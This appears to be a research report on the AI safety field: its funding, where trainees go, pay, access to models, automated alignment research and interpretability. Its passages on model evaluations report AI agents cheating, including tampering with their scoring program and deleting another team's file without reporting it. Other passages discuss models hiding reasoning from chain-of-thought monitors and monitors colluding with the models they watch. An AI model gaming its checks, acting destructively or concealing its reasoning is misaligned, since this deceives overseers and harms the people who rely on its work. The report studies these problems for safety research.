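Apollo now tests frontier companies' models while developing a product for companies that build or use AI agents. This gives it a reason to be lenient when it evaluates potential customers. In response, Apollo is reserving one of its three board seats, and later two of six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for criticising OpenAI. These directors could object publicly or resign, but they are a minority, and the announcement mentions no veto.

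Luthien, a smaller safety organisation, switched from nonprofit to for-profit for more practical reasons. It had joined a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies. It also complained that grants move too slowly for the market it wants to influence, and it was still waiting for the US tax authority to approve tax-deductible donations. Faster grants might have kept Luthien a nonprofit, but Apollo wanted to grow larger than grants were likely to support.

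More organisations may start as companies. Around a tenth of MATS alumni have co-founded a safety organisation or research team, and in autumn 2026 the programme added a track for founders. The Alignment Project offers successful applicants venture investment as well as grants. Public and charitable money for alignment may therefore increase industry's share of the field.

OpenAI's conversion could eventually send money the other way. OpenAI says in *Built to benefit everyone* that its original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and will support technical work on making AI safer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) put the nonprofit's initial stake at roughly $130 billion. One percent of that would be $1.3 billion, several times the largest sum in the table. A foundation that large could free alignment researchers from depending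 on any other donor, but its wealth would rise and fall with the value of a company that some of them are supposed to check.

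## Where do people trained in alignment go, and how much does pay matter?

Most people who finish the best-known alignment training programme stay in AI safety, but the published figures don't reliably show how many join frontier AI companies. Those companies pay junior researchers at least twice what some nonprofits do. The shortage of job openings seems to matter at least as much as pay, because many trainees who want to work at a frontier company don't get hired.

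### What the programmes report

MATS has the longest record. In January 2026 its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, gave figures for 446 past fellows in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. About 98% were employed in some capacity, and 80% had permanent jobs in AI safety, counting independent researchers living on grants. Later that year, the MATS home page listed more than 527 people and the same 80%. The group had grown by 18%, so MATS may not have recalculated the percentage.

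MATS also followed up the 36 fellows who took its funded extension from April to July 2024. ARENA, a five-week London course in machine learning skills for safety work, surveys its participants on the last day. Anthropic has told applicants to its own fellowship how many earlier fellows it offered jobs.

| Group | Who answered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All MATS fellows to January 2026 | Not stated | 80% in AI safety, including independent researchers |
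| MATS extension, 2024 | 18 of 36 | After five months, 61% full-time on AI safety and 17% without work |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 26 of 26 | Six had full-time safety posts, six were in hiring processes, 13 were applying or planned to, one was entering a related field |
| Anthropic Fellows, earlier cohorts | Not stated | More than 40% received a full-time offer |

The programmes collected all these figures themselves, and good results help them attract applicants and donors. People with good jobs are also more likely to answer a survey. Eleven of the 18 people who answered the 2024 follow-up worked full-time on AI safety, but another 18 did not answer, so the share among all 36 could be anywhere from 31% to 81%. MATS admits in a job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that its view of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be".

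ARENA heard from every participant, but too early to learn much about their careers. All six participants with jobs had secured them before the course began. ARENA also selects applicants who seem likely to choose safety over general AI development, so its graduates would probably stay in the field at a high rate even if the course taught them nothing.

Anthropic's figure counts offers, not hires. Anthropic planned its pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, and 40% of a group that size is four to six people. The company also looks for applicants interested in a full-time job there, so its fellows are a poor guide to where trainees in general end up.

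Other programmes serve different groups. SPAR, which is part-time and remote, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. The *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, an AI policy institute, counts 74 full-time fellows and lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni have gone. Such a list is weak evidence of how alumni are divided between sectors, since one person is enough to put an employer on it.

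### How many join frontier companies?

An analysis of a 2025 alumni survey by MATS gives figures for where fellows went, but they are probably wrong. The survey had 123 respondents, a little over a quarter of all fellows, and the analysis includes 106 of them. Adding up its cohorts puts about 81% of the 106 at a frontier company and 95% at an AI safety organisation, so either the two categories overlap heavily or someone miscoded the answers. The 81% figure would mean that 86 people in this small sample were at frontier companies, nearly as many as all the safety researchers McAleese counted there. That is hard to believe, even if McAleese's count is far too low.

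The 2024 follow-up is more detailed but covers only 18 people. Six were doing independent research, four were working on PhDs, three had no work and one had co-founded a safety organisation. Most of the cohort had aimed to work at a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that aim succeeding. One person joined a frontier company, in a technical job outside safety.

One in 18 is about 6%. The share is probably higher now, since Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, but it is probably well below 81%.

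Some critics of these programmes worry that they train people who then make AI more capable. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS found three people doing such work among those who had completed the programme before winter 2023–24. There may be others, because alumni who left safety for capabilities have less reason to reply.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 65% of new AI PhDs who went into industry in 2024. The PhD figure covers every kind of company, so a comparable figure for MATS would have to include start-ups. Only about 15% of MATS fellows already have a PhD, and 20% have no bachelor's degree. University departments also report what happened to their graduates, whereas MATS relies on people who choose to answer.

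Independent research also makes it difficult to compare MATS with the PhD survey. Of the 11 people in the 2024 follow-up who were working and were not PhD students, six were independent. The PhD survey would list them as self-employed and exclude them from the 65%, so a share calculated the same way for MATS would leave out more than half of its working alumni.

Frontier companies probably employ about a quarter of safety researchers now. Their share of the field would tend to grow if they hired more than that fraction of newcomers, but estimates of the fraction they hire are as far apart as 6% and 81%, so it's unclear whether they do.

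### What a researcher gives up

Frontier companies pay safety researchers as much as they pay other technical staff, according to Kidd's interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Kidd estimated that a junior engineer earned around $350,000 a year. Kidd also guessed that people at mid-level and above earned more than $1 million, but had no private data on this.

Nonprofit pay varies more. Kidd believed that METR paid more than $300,000 for most roles. Research scientists at FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though FAR.AI might have raised its pay since. The analyst post that MATS advertised in September 2026 isn't a research job, but it pays a similar $140,000 to $185,000.

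Suppose a researcher has a junior offer from a frontier company and another from a nonprofit. The table uses Kidd's estimates and ignores raises, shares and tax.

| Employer | Salary | Total over three years | Given up by not joining the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | $350,000 | $1,050,000 | – |
| METR | $300,000 | $900,000 | $150,000 |
| FAR.AI, top of range | $170,000 | $510,000 | $540,000 |
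| FAR.AI, middle of range | $135,000 | $405,000 | $645,000 |
| FAR.AI, bottom of range | $100,000 | $300,000 | $750,000 |

By the same calculation, a postdoc on an assumed salary of $70,000 would give up $840,000 over the three years, and a government researcher on an assumed $130,000 would give up $660,000.

Shares could make the gap much larger. Kidd's $350,000 may or may not include them. If it doesn't, and the company adds $150,000 in shares each year, the researcher in the middle of FAR.AI's range gives up another $450,000 over three years. That becomes $900,000 if the shares double in value, and nothing if they become worthless. A researcher whose pay reached $1 million in the third year through promotion would earn about $1.3 million more over the three years than at FAR.AI, before counting any extra shares.

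### Does pay explain where people go?

Kidd said that FAR.AI was doubling in size every year. This is weak evidence that many researchers accept lower pay than they could get elsewhere, because the people FAR.AI hires may not have had an offer from a frontier company. Learning how much pay matters would require asking people who had offers from both.

The closest thing to a survey of motives is a 2024 questionnaire in which MATS asked its extension fellows what they were unsure about in their career plans. Sixteen fellows answered it.

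- At least 60% worried about their technical experience, which direction to take, and competition for a limited number of jobs.
- Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas and location, or unstable funding, especially for independent research.
- Smaller numbers wondered whether an employer would let them choose their own research direction, or whether they were motivated enough for technical work.

MATS doesn't list low salaries among fellows' worries, although some fellows felt they were taking large personal and professional risks to enter the field. A steady income may matter more to them than a high one. But the fellows had already chosen to live on grants for several months, so they probably cared less about pay than people who never applied. They were also describing their uncertainties, so fellows who were sure they wanted more money might not have mentioned it.

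The number of available jobs does more than pay to explain where people trained in alignment went. According to Kidd, employers have the money to hire but find few candidates good enough to justify the extra work of managing them. One manager in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them. A junior researcher who needs close supervision is hard to fit into such a team, even if the company badly wants to grow. MATS interviewed employers and funders across the field and came to a similar view, that a shortage of experienced researchers makes organisations very selective about juniors. It describes the results as impressions, not a quantitative study.

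Competition has probably increased since then. Kidd estimated that applications to MATS grow 40–70% a year, while the field grows about 25%. At 50% a year, applications would more than triple in three years, while the field would roughly double.

Even very fast growth at one company doesn't create many openings. If a team of 20 triples in a year, it has 40 new posts. Three MATS cohorts of 120 would produce 360 fellows in that time, or nine for every post, and experienced researchers would also apply.

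Visas limit some people's choices regardless of pay. About 45% of the 2024 extension fellows worked remotely, mainly citing visas and personal reasons. MATS said that foreign researchers could spend up to six months on independent research in London, whereas visits to the United States were typically limited to three months at a time. Someone who can't get permission to work in California may have to turn down a company's offer there and take a lower-paid job elsewhere.

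Personal connections also affect who gets which job. In the 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Many mentors work at frontier companies, which probably helps their fellows get jobs there, though fellows can still go elsewhere. The MATS home page features four people mentored by Evan Hubinger, who is now at Anthropic. Two of them work at Anthropic, and the other two run their own organisations, Apollo Research and Timaeus.

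Pay may affect whether people leave a company more than whether they join one. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) warns of "golden handcuffs", because pay packages often reward people for staying, at least for the first few years. Some employees therefore stay longer than they think they should. People do leave for nonprofits, as Joe Benton did in 2026 by moving from Anthropic to METR, but METR is the nonprofit whose salaries come closest to the companies'.

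### Should safety researchers join frontier companies?

People in the field disagree about whether safety researchers should accept offers from frontier companies. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, last substantially revised its guidance in August 2024, after surveying people it considers experts. It concluded that some jobs at these companies are among the best ways to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, while others could do serious harm.

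Supporters of joining AI companies point out that researchers there can work with stronger models, more computing power and the people who build the systems, and can influence what the company does. Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy in 2023, which ties developing more powerful models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced comparable frameworks within about a year. However, 80,000 Hours advises against joining mainly to change a company's culture, since one employee's objections often make no difference.

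The main objection to joining a frontier company is that almost everyone there helps it build powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe. Alignment researchers can speed it up too, as they did with reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a tenth of each alignment researcher's work has this effect, ten of them speed the company up about as much as one capabilities researcher. Whether they should join then depends on how much risk the rest of their work removes. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that people disagree about which research does.

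Some supporters reply that delay can also be dangerous. If companies slow down now while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, progress could be much faster once they resume, leaving society less time to adapt. This is plausible, but it assumes that the stock of chips grows regardless of what researchers do. Better products attract investment in more chips, so researchers who improve the products also add to the stock.

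Another reply is that it is better to have a careful company in the lead than a reckless one. This argument depends on believing that a particular company is more careful, and Jacob Coxon's criticism of both OpenAI and Anthropic is one reason to doubt that.

People also defend taking a job at a frontier company by arguing that someone else would do it if they didn't. 80,000 Hours finds this unconvincing, because a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and high salaries suggest that it can't easily find another. Kidd's account of employers who can't fill their posts supports this reply. The argument that someone else would do the job also weakens the case for joining a safety team, since an easily replaced researcher would add little safety there.

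Joining a frontier company can also change the researcher. People tend to adopt their colleagues' views, so someone who arrives thinking that the company takes too many risks may come to accept those risks for social reasons. They may also accept them because they learn that they were wrong, and it is hard for them to tell which has happened. A researcher who still owns shares in a frontier company may find it harder to get a job with a government or an independent evaluator.

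Much of the disagreement is about whether companies let their safety researchers work on the most important problems. Opponents of joining argue that commercial pressure favours research that helps sell the next model. The mix of topics Delaney and colleagues found in company papers is consistent with this, but it can't show what a particular team would let a new researcher do today.

The alternatives to working at a company have also improved since 80,000 Hours revised its advice. METR and LawZero have raised money, so someone who turns down a company job today has more places to go than in 2024, and may lose relatively little salary by choosing METR.

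## Do computing power and access to frontier models draw alignment research into companies?

Companies have a large advantage in a narrow range of alignment experiments, mainly those that need partly trained frontier models or new large training runs. This advantage probably draws some researchers into companies, but it does not explain companies' share of the field well. Outsiders can do a lot through paid interfaces and with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Companies also do not consistently concentrate on the topics that need the most access.

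### The argument step by step

People who think that access draws researchers into companies reason roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can answer some questions about alignment only by experimenting on frontier models.
2. Only the companies that trained those models have them in full, including the parameters, the versions saved during training and the training code.
3. Companies don't give outsiders enough access to do these experiments.
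4. Researchers who want to do them must therefore join a company or work with one.

Even if all four steps are right, they explain companies' share of the field only if such experiments make up a sizeable part of alignment research and researchers care enough about them to choose an employer on that basis.

### What alignment experiments need

Many experiments need only a finished model that answers questions through a paid interface, so outsiders can run them. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security start-up Gray Swan writes its own tests, keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and runs each new model on them. It has published reports on 78 models.

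One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Across 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

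Universities and governments do similar work. A team based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai tested seven models from American and Chinese companies (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*). The UK AI Security Institute found models cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

Other experiments change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower task. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) worked with Christos Louizos and David Krueger, who leads a university research group, to make models' chains of thought easier to monitor. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before answering, which developers read for signs of misbehaviour. Punishing a model whenever a monitor spots bad reasoning could teach it to hide that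 reasoning. The researchers instead rewarded reasoning that carries information about the model's own output, so they needed no monitor during training. This made all three models they tested easier to monitor, after their reasoning had become less revealing.

Some experiments require running a model with altered internal settings, so researchers need its weights. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass data through the same layers several times before writing each word. Such a model can compute more without writing more, which might leave a monitor with less to read. The study varied the number of loops in two open-weight Ouro models on eight tasks. Monitorability changed between four and eight loops, and neither success rate nor reasoning length explained the changes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped model too, but outsiders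 can't run the same experiment on it because they don't have its weights.

A few experiments need a model that is only partly trained. Anthropic had an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect score. The version Anthropic released closed 72%. The released model would not have worked for this test because Anthropic had already fixed most of the failures.

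The most demanding experiments compare whole training runs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looks at how each stage of training affects two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and controlling what its written reasoning looks like.

Models with lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text better, were more capable without visible reasoning, and some architecture changes also increased this capability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. Wang and colleagues call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Doing this research at the frontier requires several frontier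 models at several stages of training, which only a few companies have.

Outsiders can still study smaller versions of the same questions. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines how reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers affects the monitorability of reasoning, including reasoning about other kinds of problems. Academics can also train a billion-parameter model from scratch on four GPUs in a few weeks and save as many intermediate versions as they like. However, someone with access to a large model has to check whether results from a small one hold for it.

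### What companies release

Companies offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through a programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send questions to a model but not see inside it. Stanford HAI found that this was the most common type of release, and that API-only releases had increased steadily since 2020. The second most common type was open weights without restrictions on use. The others included models with restricted or noncommercial licences, models available only through a hosted service without an API, and models that their developers did not release.

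Training code was much scarcer. Only four of the models came with open-source code, and 80 came with none. An outsider with a model's weights can fine-tune the model or study its internals, but needs the training code and data to repeat the training with one thing changed. The second step of the argument is therefore strongest for experiments on training itself, and weaker for experiments that can use an open-weight model instead of a closed one.

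Access through an interface can also be more limited than it seems. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what companies promised customers in their documentation in May 2026. OpenAI returned summaries of its models' reasoning and a count of the reasoning tokens (roughly, words), but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic had settings for showing the full text or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. Google displayed its models' thinking in a console beside the answer.

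Whether researchers can see a model's full reasoning or only a summary matters a good deal for research on monitoring. If a model writes one sentence about deceiving its user in ten pages of reasoning, a summary may leave that sentence out. An outsider who finds nothing suspicious in the summary can't tell whether the model had no such plan or the summary omitted it.

### How outsiders get more access

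Companies let some outsiders see more than paying customers do, usually by bringing them in for a project, inviting them to test a model before release or publishing research tools.

Anthropic's fellowship lets researchers work with the company without taking a permanent job there, though Anthropic chooses the fellows and hopes to hire some of them. For example, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an AI agent that fixes safety failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by fine-tuning the model. One author was an Anthropic fellow, one worked at Constellation, a nonprofit research centre, and one worked at Anthropic. The paper counts as industry research if a single author's company affiliation is enough.

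Pre-release testing gives outsiders access to unreleased models, but companies allow it for very few organisations. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This question is close to the one OpenAI studied, and a government institute could investigate it at the frontier without training any models. The institute could see that monitoring was getting harder, but finding out which stage of training was responsible requires a comparison like OpenAI's.

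Companies also publish tools. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests for how well a model's reasoning reveals what it is doing. Guan, Wang and colleagues later released most of the datasets and the code that calculates the main score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). Outsiders can use these on open-weight models, whose full reasoning they can read, but not in the same way on OpenAI's own models if they see only summaries of the reasoning.

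The main complaint about these arrangements is that companies decide who gets access and to what. The Future of Life Institute concluded in December 2025 that even the companies with the best safety scores lacked the independent oversight that such powerful systems require.

Some critics ask companies for figures instead of access to models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every frontier company to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without visible reasoning, as OpenAI has done. The post is an example of how outsiders can use such figures, since draganover argues from published evidence that better text prediction consistently makes models more capable without visible reasoning.

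*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a fuller set of disclosures. It treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, and gives an indicator for each. One condition is that the monitor catches harm, which can fail because the monitor is too weak or because it colludes with the model it is watching. If several indicators look bad, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

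Publishing figures like these would let outsiders do more of the analysis without access to the models. Companies would still choose which experiments to run, and outsiders would have to trust the companies' measurements.

### Does access decide where people work?

Nobody seems to have asked alignment researchers how strongly access to models affected their choice of employer. Most of the MATS fellows in the 2024 follow-up had aimed to work at a frontier company. Access may have been one reason, but pay, colleagues or the hope of influencing what the company does may also have been reasons.

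Bengio's concession to those who stay is better evidence that access matters, because he is urging them to leave. But Joe Benton could move from Anthropic to METR without giving up research on frontier models.

Access therefore seems likely to matter most to people who want to study how models are trained. People who want to test finished models can work at a government institute or METR, which can offer earlier access than any paying customer gets, without the commercial pressure of working at a company.

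### Are companies' shares highest where access matters most?

If access draws alignment research into companies, their share of the research should be highest on topics that need the fullest access. Nobody has sorted alignment papers by the access they used, but comparing topics gives a rough check. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers from three companies, and the LessWrong conference survey includes 2,328 safety papers. The last column below divides each topic's share of the company papers by its share of the conference papers. A value above 1 means the topic makes up a larger share of the company papers.

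| Topic | Access usually needed | Company share ÷ conference share |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and red-teaming | Interface | 0.5 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities or behaviour | Interface | 4.8 |
| Training with human feedback, scalable oversight | Fine-tuning | 1.5 |
| Interpretability | Weights | 0.8 |

The values don't rise down the table, as they should if computing power and model access draw alignment research into companies. Companies concentrate most on tests for dangerous capabilities, which outsiders can often do through an interface. This may be partly because companies have to test a model before anyone else can use it, which is a kind of access. But regulation also gives companies a reason to write such tests, and would do so even if outsiders got every model on the same day.

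Interpretability is the clearest exception to the prediction. It requires a model's weights, yet it makes up a slightly smaller share of company papers than of conference papers, probably because outsiders can study open-weight models. Work on human feedback fits the prediction better, but it also makes products more helpful, so companies would have a reason to do it even if access made no difference.

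This is a weak test, because the two sets of papers match only loosely and only nine company papers were about dangerous capabilities. More importantly, neither dataset has a category for research that needs partly trained models or new large training runs, which is the research most likely to come from frontier companies if the argument is right. The studies of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and of OpenAI's training stages did both come from frontier companies, but two studies are too few to establish a pattern.

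A better test would record what access to models each paper's experiments used, then compare companies' share of the papers at each level of access within a single topic. Monitorability would be a good choice, because researchers have studied it with every kind of access, from a paid interface to new training runs.

### When AI agents do the research

AI agents now do some alignment research, which has led to a newer version of the argument. If companies can turn computing power into research labour, those with the most computing power will be able to do the most research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that Anthropic has far more promising research directions than people to work on them, which gives it a reason to automate research. Their agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker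 one.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) extended this to ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it and submitted its code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could read it.

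The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

If a model starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7, for example, the method has closed half the gap. To combine several tests, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean, which drops to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't get a good score by improving on only one test.

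The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods from six experienced safety researchers.

The comparison with humans is uneven. In the study, 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to propose ideas for seven of the failures, but they couldn't test their ideas and revise them. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it also benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which agents search through many methods and people refine the promising ones.

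The fixes may also have harmed other abilities. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The models still passed the study's check for such harm, because the check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

The main experiments don't support the idea that only companies can do this kind of research. The models the agents trained were open-weight ones with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents. At Chen and colleagues' estimate of $4 an hour for each agent, the search for one failure would need:

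- 5 agents × 48 hours × $4 = $960 for using Claude
- 150 methods × half an hour = 75 hours of training on one GPU

Scoring, monitoring and the literature survey would add to this. But a university group with the usual four GPUs could do the training in a day or two, and the agents for all ten failures would cost about $10,000. The study paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

Cheap agents might help outsiders more than companies on problems like these. Starting the agents from an experienced researcher's idea didn't improve their results, so a group without senior researchers would lose little by letting the agents choose their own direction.

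Other experiments in the same study are harder to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on each of two larger open-weight models, the bigger of which had 72 billion parameters. By the same estimate, the agents would cost only about $8,000 per model, but the training would need far more hardware. Only Anthropic could repair the early Claude Opus 4.8, however little computing that took, because nobody else had the model.

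Companies' advantage in computing power will grow if the important failures are slow to appear. Chen and colleagues expect some to appear only when agents work for days at a time, and finding them reliably could take many long runs. If each attempt took two days on one GPU instead of half an hour, 150 attempts would occupy a group with four GPUs for 75 days. A company could run far more attempts in parallel, but running them all at once would keep the agents from learning from one another's results. In a single trial on sycophancy, preventing the agents from reading each other's findings reduced the share of the gap they closed from 23% to 17%.

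## Is academic interpretability research moving the other way?

Interpretability research has grown quickly outside companies, but there is little evidence that companies' share of it is shrinking. Academics probably write most of the papers, mainly about models that companies trained and released.

Interpretability means studying a model's internal activity to work out how it produces its outputs. As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the study of such activity back to the 1980s, long before it was connected to AI safety. They focus on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the steps of a model's computation.

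Paid interfaces don't return activations, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can record its activations, change some of them partway through the computation and see how that affects the output.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in the activations rarely stands for a single idea, because models spread many ideas over the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the activations x as a much longer list, f(x), in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

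f(x) = σ(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>f(x) + b<sub>dec</sub>

The network learns the Ws and bs in training, and σ sets entries below a threshold to zero. Training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖<sub>0</sub>

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the number of nonzero entries times a constant λ, which sets how strongly to favour short descriptions over accurate ones.

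If this works, each entry (or "feature") responds to something people can recognise. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) shows a feature that responds to phrases typical of online scams. Researchers can also turn features up by hand. When they turned up a set of pirate-related features, the model produced text naming plundering as its favourite activity.

### One is cheap, a full set is not

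The best public figures on cost come from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's first release of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. An autoencoder with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens on eight TPUv3 chips, which on paper are about as powerful as three A100s. Training on 8 billion tokens would therefore take:

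- 8 billion ÷ 4,096 ≈ 2 million batches
- 2 million × 0.045 seconds ≈ 24 hours

Running the text through the model to get the activations takes extra time, but an academic with the usual four GPUs could still train one autoencoder in days.

One autoencoder covers only one place in one layer. To follow a computation through the whole model, researchers need autoencoders throughout it, and Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 for their main release. That took at least 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Four A100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need about four years to do the same work. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, because regenerating them for each new attempt would have cost far more than the disks.

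Unlike earlier techniques, sparse autoencoders can be too expensive for researchers outside industry to use on a large scale. Google DeepMind gave this as its reason for releasing a full set of them.

### Who writes the papers

Interpretability is the largest of the 17 subfields in the LessWrong conference survey, with 657 papers. It overtook robustness in 2023. The survey doesn't divide these papers by sector, but a rough estimate is possible. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI appear on at most 232 of the safety papers. If 24% of those are about interpretability, as in the company papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, the three companies appear on at most about 55 of the 657, or 8%.

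The other 92% include papers from start-ups, nonprofits and other companies as well as universities. Anthropic also publishes much of its interpretability research on its own site rather than at conferences. Still, even if the true share were three times as high, the three companies would have taken part in only a quarter of the conference papers.

Two reviews of the field, written nearly two years apart, also had few authors from frontier companies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 authors, of whom five were at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, nine were at universities and most of the rest were at nonprofits. The review by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, of whom 18 have university posts. Only one works at a frontier company, and that person is also at MIT. Seven others have ties to smaller companies.

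Academic interest has risen quickly. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted topics from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences. Mechanistic interpretability grew 3.7-fold to 100 papers in 2025, while the conferences' total output grew 2.5-fold between 2021 and 2025. The count is low because it covers only papers labelled with that term. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the topic's workshop at NeurIPS 2025 drew over 600 people, about as many as McAleese counted in all of technical AI safety that year. Many attendees presumably had other main interests.

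Some groups outside universities were cutting back on all or part of their interpretability research at about the same time. MATS deliberately reduced interpretability's share of its research in early 2025, in favour of evaluations, oversight and control. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders.

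But these decisions don't amount to a retreat by industry. On McAleese's 2025 list, Anthropic had 40 interpretability researchers and the interpretability start-up Goodfire had 29 technical staff. It is unclear how many of Goodfire's researchers came from universities. Any who did were moving into industry while the field's growth at conferences was making it look more academic.

The available evidence shows that interpretability research is growing in both academia and industry, but not which is growing faster. Determining whether the academic share is rising would require a count of papers by sector for each year since 2023.

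### Which models they study

In 2023 and early 2024, most interpretability research used weak models. For *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and looked up the largest model in each for its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used no model that scored above 40%. Much better open-weight models were available by then, so the researchers suspected that engineering and hardware obstacles were part of the reason.

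There is no matching survey for 2026, but recent papers give an idea of current practice. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) investigates how models count the letters in a word, using twelve Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and a single 48-gigabyte GPU. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) covers models of up to 27 billion parameters from the same three families. Researchers still use older models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

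Models small enough for academics to use have also improved a great deal. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take up about 240 gigabytes and fit on four 80-gigabyte GPUs.

Researchers have also shifted towards models from different developers. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, identified the language models used in 157,446 scientific papers from January 2023 to June 2026. In that dataset, the papers that use several model families are the closest match to AI research. The share of these papers using Meta's Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026, while the share using Alibaba's Qwen reached 62.1%, almost level with OpenAI's GPT models. These figures cover all research with language models, so the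 mix in interpretability could differ, particularly because Gemma has so many ready-made tools.

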